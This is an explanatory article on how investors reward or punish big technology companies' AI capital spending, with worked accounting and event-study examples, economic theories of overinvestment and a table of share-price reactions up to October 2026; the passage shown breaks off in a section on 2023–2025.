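# How capital markets reward and punish AI spending, and whether that distorts AI development

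## What is an AI budget, and how do investors reward or punish it?

An AI budget is the money a company plans to spend on building and running artificial intelligence. Debate about AI budgets is mostly about capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years, in this case mainly data centres, chips and power equipment. The largest American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on capex in 2026. Investors who like a company's plan pay more for its shares or lend to it at lower interest rates, while those who dislike it sell the shares or ask for higher rates. People disagree about whether these reactions push companies into spending too much and, if so, what kind of AI results.

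### What the money buys and who spends it

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes a spending breakdown that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave investors for the third quarter of 2026. About 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. So most of the money bought equipment that Alphabet expects to replace fairly soon.

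Salaries, electricity and rented computing capacity also belong to an AI budget, but they are running costs, which accountants subtract from profit immediately. The distinction matters because many AI developers own few of the machines they use. The owners are mostly hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres), mainly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Frontier labs are the organisations that train the most capable models. Some are part of a hyperscaler, as Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their compute (the computing capacity used to train and run models). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) lists two such deals with Amazon: OpenAI has committed to use about two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own AI chips, and Anthropic up to five. The rent is a running cost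 for the lab and the chips are capex for Amazon, so adding the labs' compute bills to the hyperscalers' capex counts some machines twice.

Hyperscalers and labs have also funded their spending differently. Hyperscalers had large, profitable businesses in advertising, retail and software before the AI boom, so they could build data centres with their own cash. Labs have spent more than they earn and covered the difference with money from outside investors and lenders. That contrast has weakened. By September 2026, a London equity research firm was projecting that capex would absorb nearly all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow for the year (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*).

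### From capex to cash and profit

Capital expenditure (capex) lowers a company's free cash flow immediately, because free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex. It lowers profit later, through depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life.

Harrow Cloud is an invented company whose existing business brings in $100 billion of cash a year. It buys $60 billion of servers in year 1, $120 billion in year 2, and none after that. Each server lasts six years. To keep the sums simple, Harrow pays no tax, owns nothing else that wears out, and earns nothing extra from the new servers.

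| Harrow Cloud, $ billions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Each of years 3–6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capex | 60 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Free cash flow | 40 | −20 | 100 | 100 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Profit | 90 | 70 | 70 | 80 |

Both measures total $520 billion over the seven years, but their timing differs, which can mislead. In year 2, Harrow reports a $70 billion profit but is $20 billion short of cash, so it has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings. In year 5, it has plenty of cash, but the cost of servers it bought years earlier still reduces its profit.

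Alphabet's third quarter of 2026 looks a lot like Harrow's second year. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash and it spent $51.4 billion on capex, leaving free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Depreciation was only $8.4 billion. Capex exceeded it by $43 billion, nearly all of which will come out of profits in later years. Alphabet more than covered the cash shortfall by selling $28.7 billion of notes (a form of bond) and $12.4 billion of new shares.

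Capex explains only part of the shortfall. According to Rijo, items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and tax payments also absorbed $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. The timing of payments can greatly affect a single quarter, so analysts often look at the last four quarters together. By that measure, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to Fitzgerald.

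### How much the companies spend

Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor and an investor writing in June 2026, collected the capex of the five main hyperscalers from company filings. The last column adds the companies' guidance (public forecasts of their own spending or results) as of the end of October.

| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as forecast in June | 2026, latest guidance |
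|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 (without Oracle) |

The five companies' capex rose from 0.6% of American GDP in 2022 to a forecast 2.4% in 2026. Wachter and Wachter compare this with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the companies spend worldwide and some of the money is not for AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses and delivery.

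Totals for the same year vary from source to source, mostly for dull reasons:

- Analysts count different companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, arrives at $828 billion for 2026 by leaving out Oracle, adding up to $88 billion from SpaceX (which includes the AI developer xAI), and taking the top of each range.
- Financial years differ. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May. In the table their figures up to 2025 are for financial years, while those for 2026 approximate the calendar year. Microsoft's leap from 65 to 175 therefore spans eighteen months of growth, and the near-doubling of the five-company total is somewhat flattered too.
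- Companies treat leases and customers' equipment differently. Meta counts part of its lease payments as capex, and Amazon's line in the table leaves leases out. Oracle's figure omits chips that its customers supply or pay for in advance. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the computing hardware going into Oracle's data centres is worth 1.3 to 2 times the reported sum at peak.

Guidance figures also need careful reading. Microsoft gives its forecasts on investor calls and files no annual figure with the regulator, so analysts compiled the $175 billion in the June column. Oracle's guidance was $50 billion for the year to May 2026, and the $65 billion is an estimate for the calendar year. A change in guidance also doesn't always mean a change of plan. When Meta raised its 2026 range by $10 billion in April, it attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices, so the bigger budget buys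 much the same equipment. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft's recent $5 billion cut came from outside suppliers delivering capacity late, not from a decision to spend less.

### How investors answer a plan

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and its price reflects what investors expect those profits to be worth today. Suppose a company announces a $10 billion data centre and investors think it will bring in cash worth $12 billion in today's money. The company's market value should rise by about $2 billion, or fall by about $3 billion if they think the cash will be worth only $7 billion. If investors already expected the data centre, the share price already reflects it, so the announcement does not change the price.

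A risky spending plan can please shareholders and worry bondholders, because bondholders don't share in the extra profit if it succeeds. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price. Bondholders are owed only interest and their money back, so their main worry is whether the company can repay. When they grow nervous, the bond's price falls, its yield rises, and the company has to offer a similar yield the next time it borrows. On a bond sale the size of Alphabet's $28.7 billion, an extra half a percentage point would add roughly $140 million a year in interest.

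A lab without listed shares has no daily share price. Investors judge it when it raises money in a funding round, where they agree on a value for the whole company and buy new shares at that value. A lab valued at $90 billion before the round can raise $10 billion by giving up a 10% stake. If investors value it at $40 billion, it has to give up 20% to raise the same amount. Investors can also decline to invest, which is a much harsher punishment for a lab that depends on outside money than a one-day fall in share price is for a listed company.

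Managers of listed companies have several reasons to care about a falling share price. They and their engineers receive much of their pay in shares. Alphabet's stock-based pay came to $8.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and when the price drops, a company must hand out more shares to keep its staff equally well paid. A lower price also makes it more expensive to raise money. After a 10% fall, a company must issue about 11% more shares to raise the same sum, which leaves each existing share with a smaller fraction of the profits. A lower share price also makes a company easier for a rival to take over and attracts activist investors, who buy a stake and campaign for a change of strategy or management.

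These pressures affect companies very unevenly. A company worth trillions is unlikely to be taken over, and Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta protects him from a shareholder revolt. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which would let it pay staff and fund investment with stock without weakening his control, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The cost of raising money is probably the pressure that has grown most. A company can ignore an unfriendly market for years if it pays for everything out of its own cash, but not if it sells bonds or shares every few months. Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026) makes this point about the AI boom as a whole, but adds that Meta had no immediate need to raise money because it still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

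### Measuring a reaction

Share prices move every day for all sorts of reasons, so a fall after an announcement is weak evidence on its own. Researchers try to isolate the effect with an event study, a method that measures abnormal returns in a short window around an announcement, often one to three days. An abnormal return is a share's return minus what its usual relation to the market would have predicted. With invented numbers for Harrow Cloud, the calculation goes like this:

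1. Over the past year, Harrow's shares have gained 0.05% on a day when the market stood still, and have moved another 1.2% for every 1% move in the market.
2. Harrow raises its capex guidance on Wednesday evening. On Thursday its shares drop from $200 to $190, a return of −5%, while the market falls 1%.
3. The usual relation predicts a return of 0.05% − 1.2 × 1% = −1.15%.
4. The abnormal return is −5% − (−1.15%) = −3.85%.

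If Harrow was worth $1 trillion on Wednesday, investors have cut its value by about $38.5 billion more than the market's fall would explain. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the share price normally moves. If Harrow's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 1.5%, an abnormal return of −3.85% is more than two and a half standard deviations below zero, which is unusual. A single event is still weak evidence, so researchers average abnormal returns over many announcements.

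The method works less well for companies this large. A handful of technology companies make up an outsized share of the main American stock indexes. If one company's capex news lowers all their share prices, the index falls too, and the calculation counts part of the reaction as a general market movement.

The main difficulty in judging investors' reactions to capex is that companies almost always report it alongside earnings. The second-quarter release from Meta (2026) gave forecasts for revenue, total expenses and capex within a few sentences of one another. Its third-quarter report, on 21 October, contained even more news. Revenue beat analysts' expectations, a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health cost $9.9 billion, free cash flow turned negative, and the company raised the bottom of its capex range by $5 billion and announced its non-voting shares. Meta's shares fell 7% the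 next day, but we can't tell from the price alone how much of the fall was about AI.

Meta's good news on revenue probably hid part of investors' displeasure. A week later, Alphabet missed forecasts for revenue, adjusted earnings and free cash flow on the same evening that it signalled higher capex, and its shares fell almost 10% in after-hours trading, according to *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. Blaming the whole drop on capex would exaggerate how much investors punished the spending.

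Researchers can partly correct for this. Suppose that companies which beat revenue forecasts by as much as Harrow did usually see an abnormal return of +1.5%. The part of Harrow's reaction attributable to capex is then −3.85% − 1.5% = −5.35%. This assumes that no other important news came out that evening, which is often false. Researchers can instead study spending announcements made on a separate day, but there are far fewer of those.

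### Two meanings of overspending

Arguments about AI budgets often switch between two senses of overspending. In the private sense, a company overspends when its investment earns less than its cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require. Suppose Harrow's first $60 billion of servers bring in an extra $12 billion of cash at the end of each year for six years. The total is $72 billion, and after subtracting $10 billion a year in depreciation, Harrow reports a profit of $2 billion every year. But if investors require 10% a year, those six payments are worth only about $52 billion today. Harrow has overspent by nearly $8 billion without ever reporting a loss on the servers. To break even, it would have needed about $13.8 billion a year.

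In the social sense, a company overspends when an investment is worth less to society than it costs, which can happen even when shareholders do well. If Harrow's servers earn $14 billion a year, but $10 billion of that is business taken from a rival whose own servers now stand idle, Harrow's shareholders are satisfied but society gains much less than $14 billion. Harm to outsiders, such as higher electricity bills for a data centre's neighbours, reduces society's gain further. Harrow could also lose money on servers that give millions of people cheap access to something useful, so that its shareholders pay for a benefit that goes to everyone else. At best, a share price reflects only whether a company is overspending in the private sense.

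## Why might managers overspend when investors reward spending?

A manager who cared only about a company's long-run value would stop spending when the next dollar no longer paid for itself, even if investors rewarded a bigger budget. Economists have several explanations for why managers might spend past that point. Most long predate the AI boom, and they differ on whether the fault lies with managers, investors, or neither.

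### Spending as proof of strength

Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment...*, studied managers who care about the share price now as well as later, and who know more about their long-run projects than investors do. Earlier work had suggested that such managers would invest too little. Bebchuk and Stole showed that they invest too little when investors cannot see how much a company invests, and too much when investors can see the amount but not how productive it is.

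AI capex guidance looks a lot like the second case. Hyperscalers announce their budgets up to a year ahead, and anyone can compare them. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes a break in 2023, after which Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sharply raised their AI-related capex while Apple remained cautious. But outsiders can only guess what the new servers will earn, because company accounts don't report profits for each data centre. The rest of an AI budget fits the second case less well, because researchers' time and failed experiments are much harder to see from outside. The same managers could therefore, in principle, spend too much on buildings and too little on research.

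An invented example shows how overspending comes about. A company that spends $I billion on data centres adds 2θ√I − I billion dollars to its value. The first term is what the data centres will earn, in today's money, and the second is their cost. The square root makes each extra billion earn less than the one before, and θ measures how well the company turns compute into revenue. It is 3 for a strong company and 2 for a weak one. The best budget is θ² billion dollars, so the strong company should spend $9 billion, which adds $9 billion to its value, and the weak one should spend $4 billion, which adds $4 billion. Investors see the budget but not θ, and half of all companies are strong. Managers care equally about today's share price and the company's true value.

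1. Suppose investors take a budget of 9 as the mark of a strong company. A weak company that copies it adds only 2 × 2 × 3 − 9 = 3 to its true value, but its share price rises as if it had added 9. Its managers score the average, 6, which beats the 4 they get by being honest.
2. Investors can work this out too, so 9 stops being proof of anything. The strong company needs a budget that the weak one would not want to copy.
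3. At a budget of 16, the weak company's data centres would add 2 × 2 × 4 − 16 = 0, and its share price would reflect 8. The average is 4, no better than honesty, so it stays at its own best budget.
4. The strong company therefore spends 16. Its value is 2 × 3 × 4 − 16 = 8, which is 1 less than if investors had simply known that it was strong.

The strong company could also stay at 9 and let weak companies imitate it. Its shares would then reflect the average of 9 and 3, and its managers would score 7.5 instead of 8. If more than two thirds of companies were strong, this would be the better choice, and the weak companies would be the ones overspending.

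In this example, investors initially expect each company to add 6 billion in value on average. When one company announces a budget of 16 billion, they correctly conclude that it is strong and will add 8 billion, so its market value rises by 2 billion. An event study would record this rise as a reward for spending, but investors are rewarding the company's strength, and the last 7 billion of the budget still lowered its value. A rise in the share price after a capex announcement is therefore weak evidence that the whole budget was worth spending.

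The size of the distortion depends on how much managers care about today's share price. A weak company that copies a budget of 9 scores 3 + 6w, where w is the weight its managers put on that price. This score exceeds 4 only when w is above one sixth.

| Weight on today's price | Strong company's budget, $ billions | Value it adds, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth or less | 9 | 9 |
| One quarter | 10.8 | 8.9 |
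| One half | 16 | 8 |
| Three quarters | 21.5 | 6.3 |
| All | 27.4 | 4 |

In the last row, managers care only about the share price, and the strong company spends its entire advantage proving that it is strong.

The weight managers put on the current share price can be read as the fraction of their own shares that they expect to sell soon. Shareholders could in theory remove the temptation to overspend by forbidding managers to sell for many years. Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, explain that shareholders usually don't do this because managers sometimes need cash at short notice, and shares they can't sell at such times motivate them less. The weight is also higher at a company that is about to sell new shares.

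Companies could also curb overspending by committing to a spending limit. Almazan, Chen and Titman (2018) compare letting strong companies prove themselves with having every company commit to a maximum budget, whatever its prospects. In the example, if strong companies spend 16 to prove their strength, a company that does not yet know whether it will be strong or weak expects to add 6. If all companies commit to a limit of 6.25, the strong ones add 8.75 and the weak ones 3.75, an average of 6.25. The limit does better here because proving strength is so wasteful. With a weight of one quarter on price, proving strength requires less spending, and the average without a limit is about 6.5, more than with the limit. A limit only works if investors believe it, and capex guidance is a poor way to make a binding promise because companies can revise it, as Meta has already done more than once by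 raising its 2026 range.

This explanation is weaker when companies can prove their strength without overspending. A cloud company that can show investors signed contracts for the capacity shouldn't have to overbuild to convince them. The explanation is most plausible when a company's claim is hard to verify, such as that its future models will be better than its rivals'.

### Growth or margins

Investors in Bebchuk and Stole's model always want to know the same thing, but in Aghion and Stein's model, what they look at can change. Aghion and Stein give the example of Amazon, which analysts valued almost entirely on growth until about the end of 1999. One at Bear Stearns wrote that gross margins did not matter for online retail the way they did for shops. By March 2001, an analyst at Lehman Brothers was telling investors to stay away until margins improved. Amazon's strategy changed too. Its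 founder, Jeff Bezos, described four years of single-minded focus on growth, then almost two years spent almost exclusively on cutting costs.

In Aghion and Stein's model, managers and investors influence each other's choices. A manager divides her effort between raising sales and improving profit margins, while investors try to judge her ability because it predicts future profits. They learn most about it from whatever she is working on hardest. So when investors think a company is pursuing growth, its share price responds strongly to sales and only weakly to margins. If the manager switched to cutting costs without their knowledge, she would disappoint them on sales and get little credit for the savings. She therefore keeps pursuing growth, which confirms that investors were right to focus on sales.

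As a result, companies change strategy too late and then overdo the new one. Growth is the better strategy when the pool of unserved customers, q in the model, is above 1, and cost-cutting is better when it is below 1. In the model's numerical example, a manager who cares moderately about the share price pursues growth until q falls to 0.71, then cuts costs until q is back up to 1.41. If she cares one and a half times as much, she switches at 0.64 and 1.59.

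In another run, demand slowly dries up. A manager who ignores the share price begins to balance growth and margins in period 14 and shifts gradually towards margins until period 30. A manager who cares about the share price pursues growth until period 18, then drops it completely. This manager returns to growth when unserved customers have piled up again, and later settles on margins for good.

Having the manager announce her strategy doesn't help. If she privately expects a strong sales figure, she will want investors to watch sales, so she will announce a growth strategy whether or not growth is the better choice.

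For AI, sales growth would be something like growth in cloud revenue, which needs capex, and margins would include free cash flow. If the theory fits, hyperscalers will keep building for a while after returns start to fall, because investors are still judging them on growth, and will cut too sharply when investors turn to cash flow. Aghion and Stein also sketch, without working it out formally, what happens if investors group similar companies and value them all by the same rule. A company that would do better by being thrifty then has to pursue growth because the others in its group are doing so.

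The model assumes that managers have limited attention, but a company with enough money can hire separate people to cut costs while it builds. The model also explains overspending in a boom only as part of a cycle in which underspending follows.

### Managers with cash to spare

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, proposed that managers may overspend even without a reward from investors, because they like their companies to grow. Growth gives them more resources to control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and a growing company has more senior jobs to promote people into. Competition usually limits this spending, but the limit is weaker where an established business generates more cash than it can usefully reinvest.

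Jensen called that surplus "free cash flow", but his measure differs from the one companies publish. He meant the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital. Suppose Harrow Cloud, the invented company from earlier, takes in $100 billion a year and has $60 billion of worthwhile projects. Its free cash flow in Jensen's sense is $40 billion. If it spends $120 billion anyway, its published free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and $60 billion has gone into projects that earn less than their cost of capital. A company with negative published free cash flow can therefore still have an empire-building problem.

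Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the companies expanded. Consumption then fell, leaving the industry with too much capacity, but profits stayed high. By 1984 the ten largest oil companies had $48.5 billion of cash flow, 28% of the total for the 200 largest firms in a business magazine's survey. They kept exploring, although he cites estimates that each dollar spent on exploration produced from less than 60 cents to 90 cents of value. They also bought companies in industries they knew little about. Exxon acquired an office equipment maker and Mobil a retailer.

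Investors could see that oil companies were overspending. From 1975 to 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, while other industrial companies' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment. In empire building, unlike in other theories of overspending, investors judge the spending correctly and managers ignore them.

Hyperscalers resembled Jensen's oil companies while their older businesses paid for the data centres. They have since begun to raise money from outside investors, which Jensen thought would help because investors can judge each plan before funding it. But the recent bond sales are a weaker check than they look. In Jensen's theory, debt disciplines managers when the company hands the borrowed money to its shareholders and must then pay the interest from its own cash. A company that keeps the money it borrows has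 more to spend, and Jensen expected its share price to fall unless it had good projects that it couldn't otherwise fund.

Empire building, or managers' taste for size, doesn't explain why the hyperscalers' budgets rose sharply when they did, because these companies were already rich before 2023. It also fits poorly with companies returning money to shareholders. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, noted in Acadian's *Massive AI spending* (2025) that listed American companies were still buying back their own shares in early 2025.

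### Investors who fear being left behind

Investors themselves may want too much spending. In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007) model rational, cautious investors who put so much into a risky new technology that its expected return can be negative. They do this because they care how rich they are compared with other people, even if they feel no envy. Some of the things people will want to buy later are scarce and nobody can secure them in advance, so anyone whose peers have become rich will face higher prices.

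Suppose an AI project costs $100. It has a one in four chance of returning $360 and otherwise returns nothing, so its average return is $90. An investor who looked only at the average would refuse. But if AI pays off, everyone who invested will be bidding against her for the same houses, and that is when she would most regret having stayed out. She may accept an average loss of $10 as a kind of insurance premium. "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich," DeMarzo told Stanford Graduate School of Business. In the model, overinvestment grows with the risk of the technology, although one would expect cautious people to invest less as risk rises.

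In this account, if investors accept a return of −10%, that is the company's cost of capital, and managers who fund a project that meets it aren't overspending from their shareholders' point of view. The spending is still wasteful for society, because investors are buying protection against one another's success, and none would fall behind if they all bought less. *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles*, a companion paper by the same economists, applies the idea to share prices and finds that investors will crowd into risky shares even when the bubble is likely to burst.

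Investors may also be wrong about AI, and Lamont describes several ways this could lead to overspending. Managers who want a high share price may cater to overly optimistic investors by increasing capex. Or managers may share that excessive optimism and overspend without trying to please investors. Companies may also overbuild because of what economists call competition neglect, the failure to account for what rivals will do. One hyperscaler plans $100 billion of data centres on the assumption that it will serve the demand, another does the same, and together they build too much.

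In early 2025, Lamont doubted that shares were badly overpriced, mainly because companies tend to sell new shares when prices are too high, and they weren't selling many. That argument has weakened, at least for Alphabet, which has since sold new shares.

### A race that each company is right to join

The explanations so far might not be needed to account for heavy AI spending. If AI leads to a few very profitable winners, huge budgets could be sensible for each company individually, even if managers don't care about the share price and investors judge correctly.

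Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion in today's money, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the other four spend $16 billion each, the fifth does best by spending $16 billion too. Each has a one-in-five chance of $100 billion, worth $20 billion, for an expected profit of $4 billion. Afterwards four of the five will have lost $16 billion, and people will say that they overspent. On what they knew at the time, they didn't. There is still waste, because if all five had halved their budgets, the odds would have been the same and they would have saved $40 billion between them. (This assumes that the spending only decides who wins. If it also makes the product better or brings it forward, less of it is waste. The sums also leave out any danger from AI that the racers share.)

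*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) makes a similar argument with a different model. If the rewards for a better AI model rise exponentially with its skill, companies invest as much as they can raise, and the investment doesn't pay off for most of them. The paper compares the aftermath to a student loan crisis, with AI companies in the position of graduates who cannot repay their loans.

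Analysts commonly argue that hyperscalers have to spend to stay relevant, which makes the spending more a defensive necessity than a bet on growth. *Sink or Swim* (2026), a commentary by the asset manager GMO, reports this view but remains wary, because past investment booms have tended to come before poor returns. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that defensive capex can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little. Whether it does depends on what would have happened without the spending. A company that spends $50 billion to avoid losing $70 billion of existing business has done well for its shareholders, even if its revenue never grows.

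Some economists use companies' AI budgets to infer how much those companies expect to gain from AI. Wachter and Wachter observe that the largest companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending, and work backwards to the size of the productivity boom that the spending implies. That inference depends on the assumption that companies spend sensibly. If part of the spending is meant to impress investors, the total overstates what managers expect from AI.

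### The opposite worry

For decades, the usual complaint about the stock market was that it made companies invest too little. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) described how this can happen even when investors fully understand what managers are doing.

Suppose investors in the strong company from the first example can see its earnings but not its budget, and spending lowers earnings dollar for dollar. Each extra dollar of earnings adds 50 cents to the company's market value, because investors take it partly as a sign of a healthier business. Managers who weigh market value and true value equally now cut the budget from 9 to 4, so the spending adds 8 to true value instead of 9. Investors know the managers' incentive, expect a budget of 4 and price the shares correctly. The managers still have no reason to go back to 9. That would add 1 to true value, but earnings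 would come in 5 below expectations, which would take 2.5 off market value.

There is good evidence that companies use research and development (R&D) spending to signal their strength to investors. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) studies the aftermath of an illegal trading scandal at American mutual funds, which broke in September 2003. Savers pulled their money out, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that had nothing to do with the scandal. In an average quarter, about 11% of companies met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts by cutting R&D. A company with one standard deviation more of its shares held by the implicated funds was 16 percentage points more likely to do so. Investors rewarded the cuts when a company's exposure to those funds was high, and Aghamolla and colleagues conclude that healthy companies were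 cutting R&D to show that the fall in their share price was temporary. Companies that beat forecasts by a wide margin had less need to cut. This is Bebchuk and Stole's logic applied in the opposite direction, since companies signalled strength through a costly cut in investment instead of overspending.

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, in *Does the Stock Market Harm Investment Incentives?*, found that listed American companies invested less than similar unlisted ones and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices are sensitive to current profits. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023), in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, found that companies with long-term projects invest more when investors get better information about the distant future, which suggests that they had been holding back investment.

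These findings cover ordinary companies in ordinary times. They are a poor guide to AI capex because investors can see the budget and because capex barely affects this year's profit. Cutting $6 billion of research salaries raises this year's profit by $6 billion before tax, while cutting $6 billion of servers depreciated over six years raises it by $1 billion. Short-term pressure should therefore fall mainly on research staff while investors watch earnings, and reach data centres only when investors start to watch free cash flow.

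### Telling the accounts apart

Under several of these theories, a company's shares would rise when it announces a bigger AI budget, but they would also rise if the budget were simply a good investment. The theories differ more in what they imply about later returns and about managers who are free to ignore the share price.

| Account | Shares on a surprise budget increase | Share returns afterwards | Managers who can ignore the share price |
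|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of strength | Rise | Normal | Spend less |
| Growth or margins | Depends on what investors are watching | Normal | Change course earlier and more gradually |
| Catering to over-keen investors | Rise | Poor | Spend less |
| Empire building | Fall | Normal | Spend more |
| Fear of being left behind | Hold up, even for a losing project | Poor | Spend about as much |
| Rational race | Rise or fall, and rivals' shares tend to fall | Normal | Spend about as much |
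| Short-term pressure | Fall | Normal | Spend more |

Empire building and short-term pressure would produce the same results here, but they imply different returns on the spending. Empire builders' extra projects earn less than the cost of capital, while a company that has underinvested because of short-term pressure would earn more than that on an extra dollar.

The last column is probably the most useful and the hardest to observe. Aghion and Stein suggest comparing companies whose managers care a lot about the current share price with a control group whose managers hardly care, such as private companies or those whose managers hold large stakes they can't easily sell. Neither kind of company makes a good control in the AI industry. Private labs sell new shares so often that their managers may care about valuation more than anyone. A founder with voting control, like Mark Zuckerberg at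 Meta, can ignore investors but is also free to build an empire.

Better disclosure would be a cleaner test of whether companies are spending to prove their strength or because they are in a rational race. If hyperscalers published what their AI servers earn, in enough detail for investors to judge each company's returns, those spending to prove their strength could stop, and their budgets should shrink. Those in a rational race would have no reason to change their budgets unless the new figures altered their view of the prize or of their rivals.

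## How have US share prices responded to AI spending since 2022?

Shares in the largest American technology companies have often risen or fallen by 10% or more the day after a report that included heavy AI spending. Between 2023 and the middle of 2025, bigger budgets mostly coincided with rising share prices. Investors became more selective from late 2025, and by October 2026 one company's shares had a record fall despite very fast growth in its AI revenue.

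The table covers the main reactions up to the end of October 2026. Companies usually publish results after the market closes, so each date is the next trading day. Azure is Microsoft's cloud business and AWS (Amazon Web Services) is Amazon's. The moves are measured from one close to the next and are not adjusted for the rest of the market. Headlines often quote after-hours prices, which can mislead because few people trade then. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in the hours after its October 2026 results (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026) but ended the next day slightly lower (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries*, 2026).

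| Trading day | Company | Capex news | Results | Closing move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Apr 2024 | Meta | 2024 range up from $30–37bn to $35–40bn | Revenue above forecasts, next quarter's outlook below | −10.6% |
| 26 Apr 2024 | Alphabet | $12bn in the quarter, nearly double a year earlier | Profit above forecasts, first dividend | +10.2% |
| 31 Jul 2025 | Meta | Bottom of 2025 range up $2bn to $66bn | Strong advertising growth and revenue forecast | +11.3% |
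| 31 Jul 2025 | Microsoft | Record spending forecast for the next quarter | Azure +39% | about +4% |
| 10 Sep 2025 | Oracle | Year to May 2026 up from $25bn to $35bn | $455bn of contracted future revenue | +36% |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Meta | 2025 range up to $70–72bn, faster growth to come in 2026 | Revenue above forecasts, large one-off tax charge | −11.3% |
| 11 Dec 2025 | Oracle | Year to May 2026 up again, to $50bn | Revenue below forecasts | −10.8% |
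| 29 Jan 2026 | Meta | $115–135bn for 2026, up from $72bn in 2025 | Strong revenue forecast | about +10% |
| 29 Jan 2026 | Microsoft | $37.5bn in the quarter, above its own projection | Profit above forecasts, Azure +39% but slowing slightly | about −10% |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Alphabet | $175–185bn for 2026, up from $91bn | Google Cloud +48% | Little changed |
| 6 Feb 2026 | Amazon | $200bn for 2026, up about 60% | Mixed, AWS +24% | −5.5% |
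| 30 Apr 2026 | Alphabet | 2026 range up $5bn to $180–190bn | Google Cloud +63% | about +7% |
| 30 Apr 2026 | Meta | 2026 range up $10bn to $125–145bn | Revenue and profit above forecasts | Lost about $175bn of value |
| June 2026 | Oracle | $90–95bn for the year to May 2027 | $638bn of contracted future revenue, above forecasts | Fell |
| 23 Jul 2026 | Alphabet | 2026 range up $15bn to $195–205bn | Google Cloud +82%, first negative free cash flow | −7.1% |
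| 30 Jul 2026 | Microsoft | 2026 forecast down $15bn to $175bn, for accounting reasons | Profit above forecasts, strong Azure growth | +15.5% |
| 30 Jul 2026 | Meta | Bottom of 2026 range up $5bn to $130bn | Profit below forecasts | −8% |
| 31 Jul 2026 | Amazon | 2026 forecast up $20bn to $220bn | Profit far above forecasts, AWS +37% | +15.3% |
| 22 Oct 2026 | Meta | Bottom of 2026 range up $5bn to $135bn | Revenue above forecasts, negative free cash flow | −7% |
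| 29 Oct 2026 | Alphabet | $51.4bn in the quarter | Revenue below forecasts, Google Cloud more than doubled | −12.6% |
| 29 Oct 2026 | Microsoft | 2026 forecast down $5bn to $170bn | Profit above forecasts, Azure +48% | Slightly lower |

### Enthusiasm with conditions, 2023 to 2025

Investors were sceptical just before the boom, and Meta's shares lost about a quarter of their value in one day in October 2022 after it forecast higher spending. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and investors' mood changed over the following year. *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) describes a years-long tacit agreement that companies could spend lavishly on AI and their shares would rise as long as revenue did.

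Revenue affected how investors responded to AI spending early on. In April 2024, Meta and Alphabet reported sharply higher AI spending within a day of each other. Meta's shares fell 10.6% after it also gave a disappointing revenue forecast. Alphabet also reported good profits and announced its first dividend and a plan to buy back $70 billion of shares, and its shares rose 10.2%.

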